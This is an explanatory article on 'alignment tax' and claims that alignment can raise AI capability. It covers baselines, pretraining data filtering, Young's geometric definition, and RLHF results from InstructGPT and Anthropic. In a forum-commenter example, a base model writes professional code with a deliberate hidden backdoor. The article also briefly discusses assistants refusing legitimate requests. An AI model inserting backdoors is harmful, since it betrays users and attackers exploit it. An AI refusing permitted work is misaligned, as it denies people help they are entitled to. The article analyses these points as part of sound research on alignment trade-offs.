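# Negative alignment tax claims in AI safety: what they mean and how they are used

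## What is an alignment tax, and what would make it negative?

An alignment tax is anything extra that developers spend or give up to make an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. An aligned system, roughly, is one that does what people want without causing harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) summarizes this as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Besides money, the tax can include developer time, extra computing power and lost performance, according to *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. "Safety tax" usually means the same thing.

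An alignment tax is negative when the aligned system is more capable than the unaligned one. Researchers first made this claim about training on human feedback, the method that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. Some now make it about an earlier stage, pretraining, in which developers can filter or add to the text the model learns from.

### How developers build a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The result, a base model, can continue a passage but won't necessarily answer a question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Many developers now end pretraining with a short stage on selected, higher-quality data, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard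 definition.

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) were trained on far less data in the first step of post-training than in pretraining. They had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and midtraining used another 50 billion. The first step of post-training used only about 4 billion, from 2.15 million example conversations.

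The best-known kind of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked different answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

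Developers also decide what goes into the training text. Quality filtering removes pages that are uninformative, duplicated or badly written, usually to make the model more capable. Safety filtering removes text that developers judge harmful or dangerous, which can include more than recipes for weapons. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data because it discussed AI. They suspected that a model trained on a lot of text about misbehaving AIs would come to act like one. Developers can also add safety data, which is text that teaches safe behaviour and is often written by another model. In the same experiments, the safety data was millions of machine-written news articles, stories and textbook chapters about AIs making the right choice when a worse one looked tempting, and it made up about 1% of the training text.

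### Where the idea came from

The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward an early version in 2017, measured in time. His page *aligning adds time* imagines two projects with the same ideas for making AI capable and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

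The case for it rests largely on ordinary engineering, where strict safety or reliability requirements tend to add at least that much. Yudkowsky mentions rockets, hospital equipment, and NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line of code. These examples are reasonable grounds for a first guess, but they aren't measurements of anything in AI. A reader who thinks AI training differs from rocket design in the relevant way could fairly start from another number.

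The phrase itself came a little later. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano saw a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". So by 2019 the idea covered lost ability as well as lost time, but most later papers measure only lost ability.

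The size of the tax matters because developers can avoid it by skipping alignment. Those that do can sell a cheaper or stronger product, or sell it sooner. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers may never adopt a technique with a high tax, however well it works, and that future systems could stay unaligned as a result.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with two ways of responding to the tax, which are to pay it or to reduce it. Someone might persuade individual developers to pay, or a group of developers might coordinate so that all of them pay. Reducing the tax means either speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that developers already know how to align or making other algorithms easier to align.

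There are recent examples of developers accepting an alignment tax. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. It also asks for shared standards so that developers do not fall behind for taking more care, which is Christiano's coordination route. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded in September that a slower pace has drawbacks and called the slower pace "well worth this cost", in remarks reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

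The second response, reducing the tax, would produce a negative tax if it went below zero. The idea appeals mainly because developers would then want the aligned system for selfish reasons, so persuasion and coordination would be unnecessary.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in a post called *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

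- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model performs at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. The definition works one capability at a time, so the same model can pay on translation and not on coding.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work: researchers' time, computing power, payment for human feedback. Leike's guess for InstructGPT, which he called "pretty rough", was 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop.
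- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of the post it was down to about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

A single decision can involve more than one of these taxes. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of what users had authorised, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The delay is a time-to-deployment tax. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", meaning that a model which is more careful about permission may give up sooner when a task gets difficult, which would be a performance tax.

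The three parts have different units, and even the performance tax is hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious how much four points on a reading test matter. Leike suggested converting the performance loss into computing power. Developers can often improve a model's results by using more compute at inference, when the model is run. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, the model writes n answers and some procedure picks the best. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to return from Z′ to Z, the tax is T%.

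If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it writes two answers where the baseline wrote one, so it uses twice the compute and the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, the model needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks. Leike miscalculates the tax as 40% by multiplying 4 by 10%. The baseline would have written one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three of the four are extra. Total compute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline's, and the tax is 30%.

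The conversion works only if more attempts can recover the loss, which is plausible for a model that has become somewhat less accurate. It fails for a model that refuses a legitimate request every time, because no amount of sampling will produce an answer. Where the conversion works, it also applies to gains. An aligned model that reached the baseline's score with half the compute would have a tax of −50%.

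The acceptable alignment tax depends on what the system is for. Leike thought even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he added that the products also differed in other ways.

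Developers could probably bear a large tax on AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose these systems do the alignment work for each new generation of models, and that this work would cost 1% of the new model's development budget without the tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. Leike expected delay to be a more serious problem than cost, since alignment work that fell behind capabilities would force a slowdown.

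### Which way the sign runs

The convention is a subtraction:

performance tax = baseline score − aligned model's score

If the baseline scores 70 on a test and the aligned model scores 66, the performance tax is 4 points. If the aligned model scores 73, the performance tax is negative, at −3 points. The formula assumes that higher scores are better, so for an error rate the subtraction must be reversed.

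Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax with this same subtraction, taking the pretrained model as the baseline. Other definitions rule out a negative value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, subtract in the same direction but replace anything below zero with zero, so a model that gained ten points and a model that did not change both have a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, under which safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. Counting papers for and against a negative tax is therefore risky, because a result reported as "no safety tax" may be a gain.

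Papers also differ on what they count as a loss. *Safety Tax* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses when safety training follows reasoning training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) counts any loss of usefulness on harmless requests, but its definition excludes filtering harmful data, the method behind many of the newer negative tax claims.

A negative performance tax does not make the whole alignment tax negative. Ouyang and colleagues found that training InstructGPT with human feedback by itself lowered scores on several standard language tests. When they mixed some pretraining text back in, the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, so the performance tax on that test was negative. The same model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation, where the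 tax was positive.

The other two taxes were positive. OpenAI had to pay the contractors and buy more computing. Training the model that imitated the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the final one took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion per second.) The nine months also count as a tax. Someone who says that InstructGPT had a negative alignment tax may be right about HellaSwag, but would need a further argument that the gain was worth more than the money and time OpenAI spent to get it.

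The original scale, described in the LessWrong entry, has two extremes. At "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so developers can only choose between an unaligned system and no system. At "No Tax", alignment loses no performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. "No Tax" is the best case on this scale, which stops at zero, and the entry describes reality as likely to lie between the extremes. In a 2024 post called *the case for a negative alignment tax*, the company AE Studio proposed a better best case, in which alignment makes the system more capable.

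One commenter there argued that the tax cannot be negative. If human raters can reward an assistant for being both helpful and harmless, they can also reward one for helpfulness alone, and the commenter doubted that the second assistant would be less capable. On that view, InstructGPT should be compared with the most capable assistant OpenAI could have trained if it had not cared about harm, rather than with GPT-3.

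## Compared with what baseline is the tax negative?

InstructGPT can have a negative tax compared with GPT-3 and a positive one compared with a purely helpful assistant that OpenAI never trained. When a tax is called negative, readers therefore need to know the baseline, and there are at least seven candidates.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The base model, before post-training | What did post-training as a whole do to the score? |
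| A helpful-only model | What does it cost to make an assistant avoid harm? |
| A model trained on the unfiltered corpus, for the same number of tokens | Should a developer who has this corpus filter it? |
| A model whose corpus lost an equal share at random | Does it matter which documents the filter removed? |
| A quality-matched baseline | What does the safety aim cost a developer who already curates text well? |
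| A model given the same amount of neutral synthetic text | Did the safety content matter, or would any machine-written text have done the same? |
| A competitor's best model | Do customers give anything up by choosing the aligned model? |

### Baselines for assistants

The base model is the easiest baseline to find, since every assistant started as one, but comparing an assistant with it reveals little about safety. The comparison combines the effect of learning to answer questions, which helps a model on many tests, with the effect of learning to refuse dangerous requests, which may hurt it on some.

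AE Studio's post, *the case for a negative alignment tax*, compares GPT-4 with its base model and describes GPT-4 as far more useful and far more aligned. The post's opening summary uses a different baseline, an "equally capable but unaligned" AI. The performance tax is zero by definition against that baseline, so only the time and money spent on the two systems could differ.

A paper can also define the tax with one baseline and measure it with another. Sun and colleagues name the pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which are already assistants. They therefore measure the tax of giving an assistant more safety training. That number is arguably more useful, but it isn't comparable with a result that uses GPT-3 as the baseline.

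Comparing the harmless assistant with a helpful-only model isolates the effect of harmlessness training, which a comparison with the base model mixes with the other effects of post-training. To make the helpful-only model, the developer takes the same base model and runs the same post-training on the same budget, but asks raters to ignore harm. If the harmless assistant scores lower than the helpful-only model, the difference is the tax from harmlessness training. If it scores higher, the tax is negative, and harmlessness training has taught the model something useful that helpfulness training did not.

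Customers care about how a model compares with the best one a competitor sells. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses this baseline in its DALL·E 2 example. The comparison matters for whether developers adopt an alignment technique, but it is a poor measure of what the technique does, because two companies' models also differ in data, computing power and staff. A company with twice its rival's computing power could have a negative tax by this measure even if alignment made its model much less capable, because the model could still outperform the rival's.

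### Baselines for pretraining data

Filtering changes which text a model trains on, and it also reduces the amount unless the developer replaces what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered out text relevant to biological risks, kept the amount fixed at 550 billion tokens. The baseline trained on unfiltered text. The stricter of two filters removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the filtered model went through the remaining text slightly more than once to reach the same total. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they removed discussion of AI. Their filtered model saw 453.5 billion distinct tokens in pretraining and 46.5 billion repeated ones.

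Two corpora of the same length can still differ in subject. A blocklist aimed at dangerous biology also catches some ordinary biology, so replacing the removed documents with general web text leaves less science in the corpus. *Deep Ignorance* addressed this in the late-stage data for its milder filter by using a classifier to check the documents the blocklist had flagged. It then replaced the removed documents with harmless flagged ones to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

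A comparison at equal tokens is enough for a developer deciding whether to filter a particular corpus, but it doesn't show why the score changed. The filtered model might do worse because its training data contained more repeats, or because filtering removed useful facts. A second model could be trained on the same corpus with an equal share of documents removed at random and the gap refilled in the same way. Its training data would contain just as many repeats, so any difference in score between the two models would come from which documents were removed.

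For *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial data set about drugs and their effects, in which a model should answer ordinary medical questions but not explain how to cause a harmful effect. Removing every statement that mentioned a harmful effect, including plain descriptions of side effects, lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. They attribute the fall to the loss of useful knowledge, which is plausible. Comparing this result with a run that removed the same number of statements at random would show how much of the fall came from losing those particular facts.

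Beating random removal doesn't show that the gain comes from safety, though. Harmful web pages may also tend to be badly written, and a safety filter would then beat random removal simply by removing worse text. To rule this out, the baseline's data has to be as well curated as the aligned model's, but with no safety aim.

Li and colleagues come close to this in their main experiment, where both models learn from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus already filtered for quality. For the safety model, they inserted a short label after each segment of text to mark it as safe or unsafe, and they added similar labels in post-training. Both models have the same source text, so cleaner text can't explain a difference between them. But FineWeb-Edu's makers also filtered it for safety, and the baseline's post-training data included examples of refusing harmful requests. The comparison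 therefore measures how one more safety method changes the capabilities of a model that already has some safety training, not the effect of safety methods as a whole.

A study that adds training text needs a different control. Tice and colleagues added their safety data to the text the baseline was trained on, so the aligned model had slightly more training. The machine-written text might also have improved the model regardless of its subject. Training a model with the same amount of machine-written text on a neutral subject would control for both, but none of their four main models was trained this way.

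The missing control matters for losses too. Tice and colleagues suggest that some of the capability their aligned models lost may have come from adding any new text to a corpus that its makers had tuned closely to standard benchmarks. If so, adding stories about gardening would have caused that part of the loss too, and it isn't really a tax on alignment. They also trained a model on an equal amount of synthetic text about misbehaving AIs, in the same formats. That model isn't a neutral control, but it would have been a useful check, and they left it out of their main capability comparison.

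A control can also isolate the timing of safety data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares a model that sees reflections throughout pretraining with one that sees them only in midtraining. The late version gets the same annotated documents again but is trained only to predict the reflections, so both models learn from the same tokens. Testing whether the reflections' safety content affects capability would require another run, with reflections about something else.

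### Separating quality from safety

Suppose a developer cleans up a corpus, removes harmful text in the same pass, and gets a better model. The developer can work out how much of the improvement comes from removing the harmful text by comparing the scores of three models, trained on the raw corpus, the cleaned corpus with the harmful text left in, and the cleaned corpus with it removed.

safe-curated − raw = (quality-matched − raw) + (safe-curated − quality-matched)

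The equation holds for any scores because the quality-matched score cancels out on the right. The difference between the quality-matched and raw models' scores is the effect of better text. Only the difference between the safe-curated and quality-matched models' scores measures the alignment tax.

Suppose, for illustration, that the raw model scores 40, the quality-matched model 46 and the safe-curated model 45. Curation raised the score by 5 points overall, with better text adding 6 and safety subtracting 1. The tax is therefore 40 − 45 = −5 against the raw model and 46 − 45 = +1 against the quality-matched model. A developer who announced a negative tax of 5 points would be reporting a real improvement but crediting safety for a gain that came from better text.

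The tax depends heavily on how good the quality-matched model is, which the equation doesn't specify. If the developer had put less effort into the matching and that model scored only 44, the tax would be −1, while with more effort and a score of 48, it would be +3. A paper therefore needs to describe how the researchers matched the baseline for quality. One reasonable procedure is to put the whole corpus through a single quality filter, set aside a copy for the baseline, remove unsafe text from the other copy, and replace it with text that passed the same filter.

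The performance lost to safety is also harder to measure than the total improvement, because it is likely to be smaller. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different scores, since each starts from different random numbers. If this moves a score by a point or so, the 1-point loss in the example can't be distinguished from random variation, though the 5-point gain still can. The remedy is to repeat each run several times, which is expensive, and Tice and colleagues say they couldn't afford it.

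The tax could be negative even against a quality-matched model. If the safe-curated model scored 47, safety would appear to have added a point. That might be because learning about good conduct helps a model with other tasks, or because the safety filter caught some junk that the quality filter had missed. In the second case, a better quality filter would add the same point, and the advantage of safe curation would disappear. The forum post *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* raises the possibility of a tax that is negative only temporarily, and this is one way it could happen.

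### Is zero the lowest possible tax?

Some readers of AE Studio's post thought the concept of a negative tax made no sense. The commenter who doubted that a harmless assistant could beat a purely helpful one gave a second example, an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Considering whether the action will work and what its drawbacks are should make the agent more capable. Considering the ethics as well takes slightly longer, so alignment has a small positive tax. The agent may still do better than one that doesn't think ahead, but the improvement comes from thinking ahead rather than from considering the ethics.

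The commenter conceded that an aligned model might take less work to create when training uses human feedback. Raters who get no instructions about what to reward will probably prefer answers that are both helpful and ethical, so a developer who wanted only helpfulness would have to do extra work to separate the two. The commenter still expected the aligned model to be worse to use, because it refuses some requests.

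Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that developers can use some techniques, such as thinking ahead, for either alignment or capability, while others, such as human-feedback training, inherently improve both. His evidence was that every major lab uses human feedback, including some that seem to care little about alignment. He also thought it a stretch to count refusals as a loss of capability when the improvement over the base model was so much larger.

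The commenter has the better argument about human feedback. Wide adoption shows that training on human preferences works better than not doing so. It doesn't show that the preference for harmless answers contributed anything, and a lab that cared only about capability would want the method either way. Weighing the extent of the refusals against the improvement over the base model again uses the base model as the baseline, which the commenter had objected to.

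The general claim that zero is a floor is less secure, because it depends on what the baseline developer may do. Suppose an aligned model scores 48 and nobody can get above 46 without the safety data. If the baseline is the most capable model anyone could build, a developer who cared only about capability would use the safety data too and also score 48, so the tax is zero. If the baseline has to be an unaligned model, it can score at most 46, so the tax is −2. An alignment tax is usually defined relative to an unaligned alternative, so Rosenblatt's kind of technique is possible in principle. Showing that one exists would take a serious attempt to match its results without the alignment, and he doesn't offer such an attempt.

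Another commenter objected more abstractly that an agent pursuing goal A will achieve less of A if it also has to serve goal B. This is true by definition for an ideal agent, because an agent with only goal A could do anything that an agent with both goals does. Rosenblatt answered that developers should build agents whose own goals include other people's interests, so that nothing outside their goals holds them back. That changes the goal used to measure the agent, and the loss remains under the original measure. He added that important social skills may depend on caring about others. This is a better reply, since real training doesn't produce ideal agents and caring might be the easiest way for an agent to learn those skills, but it is a guess about how training works.

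A third reader would count only the alignment methods that fail to increase capability cost-effectively. The tax then can't be negative, just as it can't when *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines it as a loss. This approach has little to recommend it, because it excludes the cases that a developer choosing a method would most want to know about. A stronger point in the same comment was that if a lab knows a cheaper way to gain capability, spending on alignment has a positive tax even when it produces some gain, because the other method would have produced more. Rosenblatt said this risked "a definitions dispute" and that alignment techniques might sometimes be the most cost-effective route to a particular capability. He thereby accepted the commenter's test, which requires comparing an alignment technique with the best other use of the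 same budget.

### The average cost and the gap between safe and dangerous AI

Another commenter on *the case for a negative alignment tax* questioned whether a negative tax is good news, without disputing the concept itself. The commenter listed three possible meanings of "alignment tax". In these definitions, transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally.

- How much harder it is to build the nearest friendly transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one.
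- How much harder transformative AI is likely to be to build if it has to be friendly than if it can be either.
- How much an average piece of alignment work takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI.

The average cost of alignment work can be negative while both of the other quantities stay positive. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous system needs 100 units of work and a friendly one needs 150. Alignment researchers then discover a training method that makes every model more capable, which reduces the work needed for each system by 20 units. The average cost of their work is therefore negative. But the friendly system still needs 50 more units than the dangerous one, and the dangerous one arrives sooner than it would have without their work.

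The commenter thought it far too hasty to call this situation optimistic. AE Studio agreed that a negative average tax doesn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it was referring more specifically to techniques so useful that developers who only want capability would switch to them from methods that offer similar gains without the safety.

That reply is consistent, but it requires stronger evidence. In the example, the friendly system would have to cost less than the dangerous one, say 90 units against 100. A higher benchmark score for an aligned model can't establish this, because it measures something like the average cost, and a developer might be able to get the same score from the same method without the alignment. The objection succeeds against anyone who takes a negative performance tax as evidence that safe AI is winning the race.

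### When usefulness counts as alignment

The remaining objection is double counting. A commenter pointed out that an AI that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so GPT-4's gains in usefulness and alignment over its base model may be one improvement counted twice. *Alignment and capabilities*, an EA Forum post, makes the same point with chess. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, and the programmer intends the program to win, then a program that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned.

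The commenter gave two examples of what a real alignment tax would look like. In the first, the base model would occasionally display great competence, given exactly the right prompt and some luck. In the second, the base model would write professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker), while the trained model would reliably write novice-looking code with no backdoors. In both cases the base model has an ability its owner can't rely on, and alignment gives up some of that ability for reliability.

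The authors did not reply to this comment, which raises a serious problem for comparisons with a base model. When a model starts following instructions, its score can rise on tests of knowledge it already had. Researchers can reduce this effect by helping the base model show what it knows, for example with worked examples in the prompt or a little training on the test format, so that both models attempt the question. If the instruction-following model still scores higher, the gain is more likely to be in ability.

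Alignment and ability overlap only partly, though. Leaving out backdoors, admitting mistakes and refusing to help with a weapon are parts of alignment that don't make a program better at chess. If these behaviors improved and scores on an independent test of ability also rose, the two gains would not be the same gain counted twice.

### Young's geometric definition

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax mathematically, based on what happens inside the model. At each layer, a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the point in the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving it in a capability direction raises the score on some skill, such as arithmetic.

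Alignment training moves the point by a limited distance, B, because the usual methods penalize a model for drifting too far from where it started. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the point travels in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is how far it travels in the capability direction. The angle between the two directions is α. For a given capability change, the largest possible safety gain is

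ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the two directions are at a right angle, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1, so a developer can move the whole distance towards safety without affecting capability. At any other angle, moving in one direction also means moving forwards or backwards in the other, unless the developer deliberately chooses a path that leaves the other unchanged.

Young then defines the alignment tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. With a single capability, the rate is cos² α. A rate of 0 means that safety can improve without capability loss, and a rate of 1 means, in Young's words, that "any safety gain requires capability loss".

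The paper also derives a result it labels "negative tax". If a developer aims for a capability improvement that points partly towards safety, the total safety gain is larger than the remaining distance could have produced by itself. Here capability work helps safety, whereas the usual claim is that safety work helps capability. The usual claim follows from the same geometry, because a developer who moves the full distance B straight towards safety changes capability by B cos α, which is a gain whenever α is below 90°.

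The tax rate can't show this gain, because squaring removes the sign. The table below covers the case where B = 1 and the developer moves straight towards safety. Its last column uses a different baseline, a model that moved the same distance straight towards capability and so gained 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Young's tax rate | Capability change | Performance tax against the original model | Performance tax against the capability-only model |
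|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, although capability rises at 60° and falls at 120°. The mistake is largest at 0°, when the two directions coincide. There the paper's own formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise by equal amounts. Yet Young calls this the "entangled regime" and describes it as the hard problem, in which gains in safety reduce capability almost one for one. That forced loss happens at 180°, when the directions are opposite.

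Young may have been thinking of the safety direction as marking dangerous content that training has to remove. In chemistry, one of the paper's examples, the knowledge needed for legitimate work overlaps with that needed to make dangerous compounds, so removing the danger would also remove the skill. But in the formula, movement along the safety direction counts as a gain, so this reading needs the opposite sign.

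The tax rate measures how tightly safety and capability are linked. If a developer holds capability exactly fixed, the most safety available is B√(1 − tax rate), or about 0.87B at both 60° and 120°. The two angles give the same result because the developer isn't using the overlap in either case. To tell whether the link helps or hurts, a developer needs cos α itself, since squaring it removes the sign.

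This weakens some of the paper's claims about evidence. Young suggests that developers could measure each skill's tax rate before alignment training to learn which skills will suffer. But a high rate would indicate only that a skill will change, and it might improve. Young also attributes the finding that reasoning degrades more than other abilities to a high tax rate on reasoning, but a high rate would fit equally well with reasoning getting better.

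The sign problem also affects the paper's prediction about larger models. Young divides the tax rate into an accidental part and a permanent one. The accidental part exists because a small model must fit unrelated concepts into too few dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow, as long as the number of skills grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The permanent part comes from the tasks themselves. For instance, persuading someone and manipulating them both require a good model of what the person believes, and a bigger network won't change that. If the argument is right, a capability gain that came from accidental overlap should also fade with scale, while one that came from the tasks should last. Young proposes testing the prediction across a family of models but leaves the experiment for future work.

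The last column of the table is not in Young's paper, but it follows from the definitions. No step of length B can raise capability by more than B, so the tax against a model that used the whole step for capability is never below zero, which is the commenter's floor. At 60°, the aligned model's tax is −0.5 against the model it started from and +0.5 against the best capability-only use of the same training.

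Young's results hold only for small changes to an existing model. A developer who filters or adds pretraining data trains a new model from scratch, and the new model's safety and capability directions may differ from the existing model's. The geometry therefore can't predict the sign of the tax for pretraining.

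## What did the "alignment bonus" from human-feedback training show?

The idea that alignment could make a model more capable comes from experiments on language assistants in 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" for part of their results. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues listed "alignment bonuses" among the main findings of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, published between the two, reported mostly taxes. All three papers measured capability against a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so their benchmark scores don't isolate how much capability is lost by training a model to avoid harm.

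### A prompt that helped only the large models

Askell and colleagues put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each question instead of using human feedback to change their models. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The baseline was the same model without the prompt. In one respect this is the cleanest comparison of the three, since both conditions use the same weights and only the prompt differs.

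The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the coding tests, versions with extra training on Python wrote short functions, which the team ran to see if they worked. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at coding and the 13-billion and 52-billion models noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. Changing the formatting of the Lambada questions moved scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in either direction.

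The coding gain is hard to credit to alignment. The prompt contained many examples of an assistant giving correct answers but none of it refusing a dangerous request, and the team also rephrased each test question as part of a conversation. A model that predicts text will probably write better code if the preceding text suggests that a competent person is about to reply. A prompt of the same length showing a competent assistant with no scruples would have tested this. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

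### InstructGPT lost ability and then recovered most of it

OpenAI's results looked worse at first. The table gives scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. "No examples" means the model saw only the question, and "examples" means it first saw a few solved questions. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. RTE tests whether the model can tell if a statement follows from a passage.

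| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | After human feedback with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
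| French to English, examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE, no examples | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE, examples | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Training on human feedback alone lowered the model's scores by about 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation when it was given no examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that a later study by Lin and colleagues found losses in the same areas, translation and reading comprehension, and in general question answering.

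Ouyang and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost scores. They first raised the penalty for drifting away from the original model to 100 times its default, but the scores did not fully recover and the model earned less reward. Mixing pretraining text into the training worked better. It doubled the training time but brought most scores close to GPT-3's, although the score on DROP with no examples in the prompt was still 12 points lower.

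HellaSwag is the usual example of a negative tax, but the table suggests that human feedback did not cause the gain. Feedback alone lowered the score by about 4 points, and the score rose above GPT-3's only when the model also got more pretraining text. GPT-3 might have gained just as much from the same extra text without human feedback, but the published results don't include that model. RTE is a better candidate, because feedback alone raised the score by 14 points. However, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did worse on RTE than the 6-billion-parameter version (61.4 against 68.2, with examples), so the larger model was probably failing to use an ability it had.

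In the paper's most famous result, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The smaller model did much worse on the usual tests, scoring 55.2 on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 78.1, and 25.8 on translation against 38.9. An assistant that does what the customer asked can be more useful than a far more knowledgeable model that rambles, and that may matter most to a company selling access to models. But the result shows that people can prefer an aligned model's answers even when its measured ability is much lower, so a claim of a negative tax needs to specify whether it is about preference or ability.

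### Anthropic's bonus above ten billion parameters

Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then averaged scores over seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language, with plain language models of the same size as the baseline. The result depended on size:

- Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters paid what the paper calls "severe" taxes across a wide range of tests.
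- The 13-billion and 52-billion models beat their baselines when they saw no examples. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.
- When the prompt included solved examples, the large models did about as well as their baselines.

In a separate experiment, they applied the same human-feedback training, which contained hardly any code, to models that already had extra training on Python. Small models got worse at HumanEval, one of the coding tests from the 2021 paper, and large ones got better. The 52-billion-parameter model scored higher than its baseline whether each model had one attempt at a problem or a hundred.

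The paper concluded that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance" and that there is little reason to deploy a model without it. The scores support this for the large models when they are compared with the plain language model. But Bai and colleagues note that the programming gain was modest, and that a plain code model whose prompt included a couple of code examples did slightly better than the human-feedback model. The tax on programming was therefore negative compared with the unprompted code model, but slightly positive compared with the same model given a good prompt.

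### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

Solved examples mostly show a model what kind of task it faces and what an answer should look like. They don't teach it much about history or grammar. If human feedback had given the large models new knowledge, their lead in the tests without examples should have remained in the tests with examples. On average it didn't, which suggests that the training, like the examples, brought out abilities the models already had. Researchers call this elicitation.

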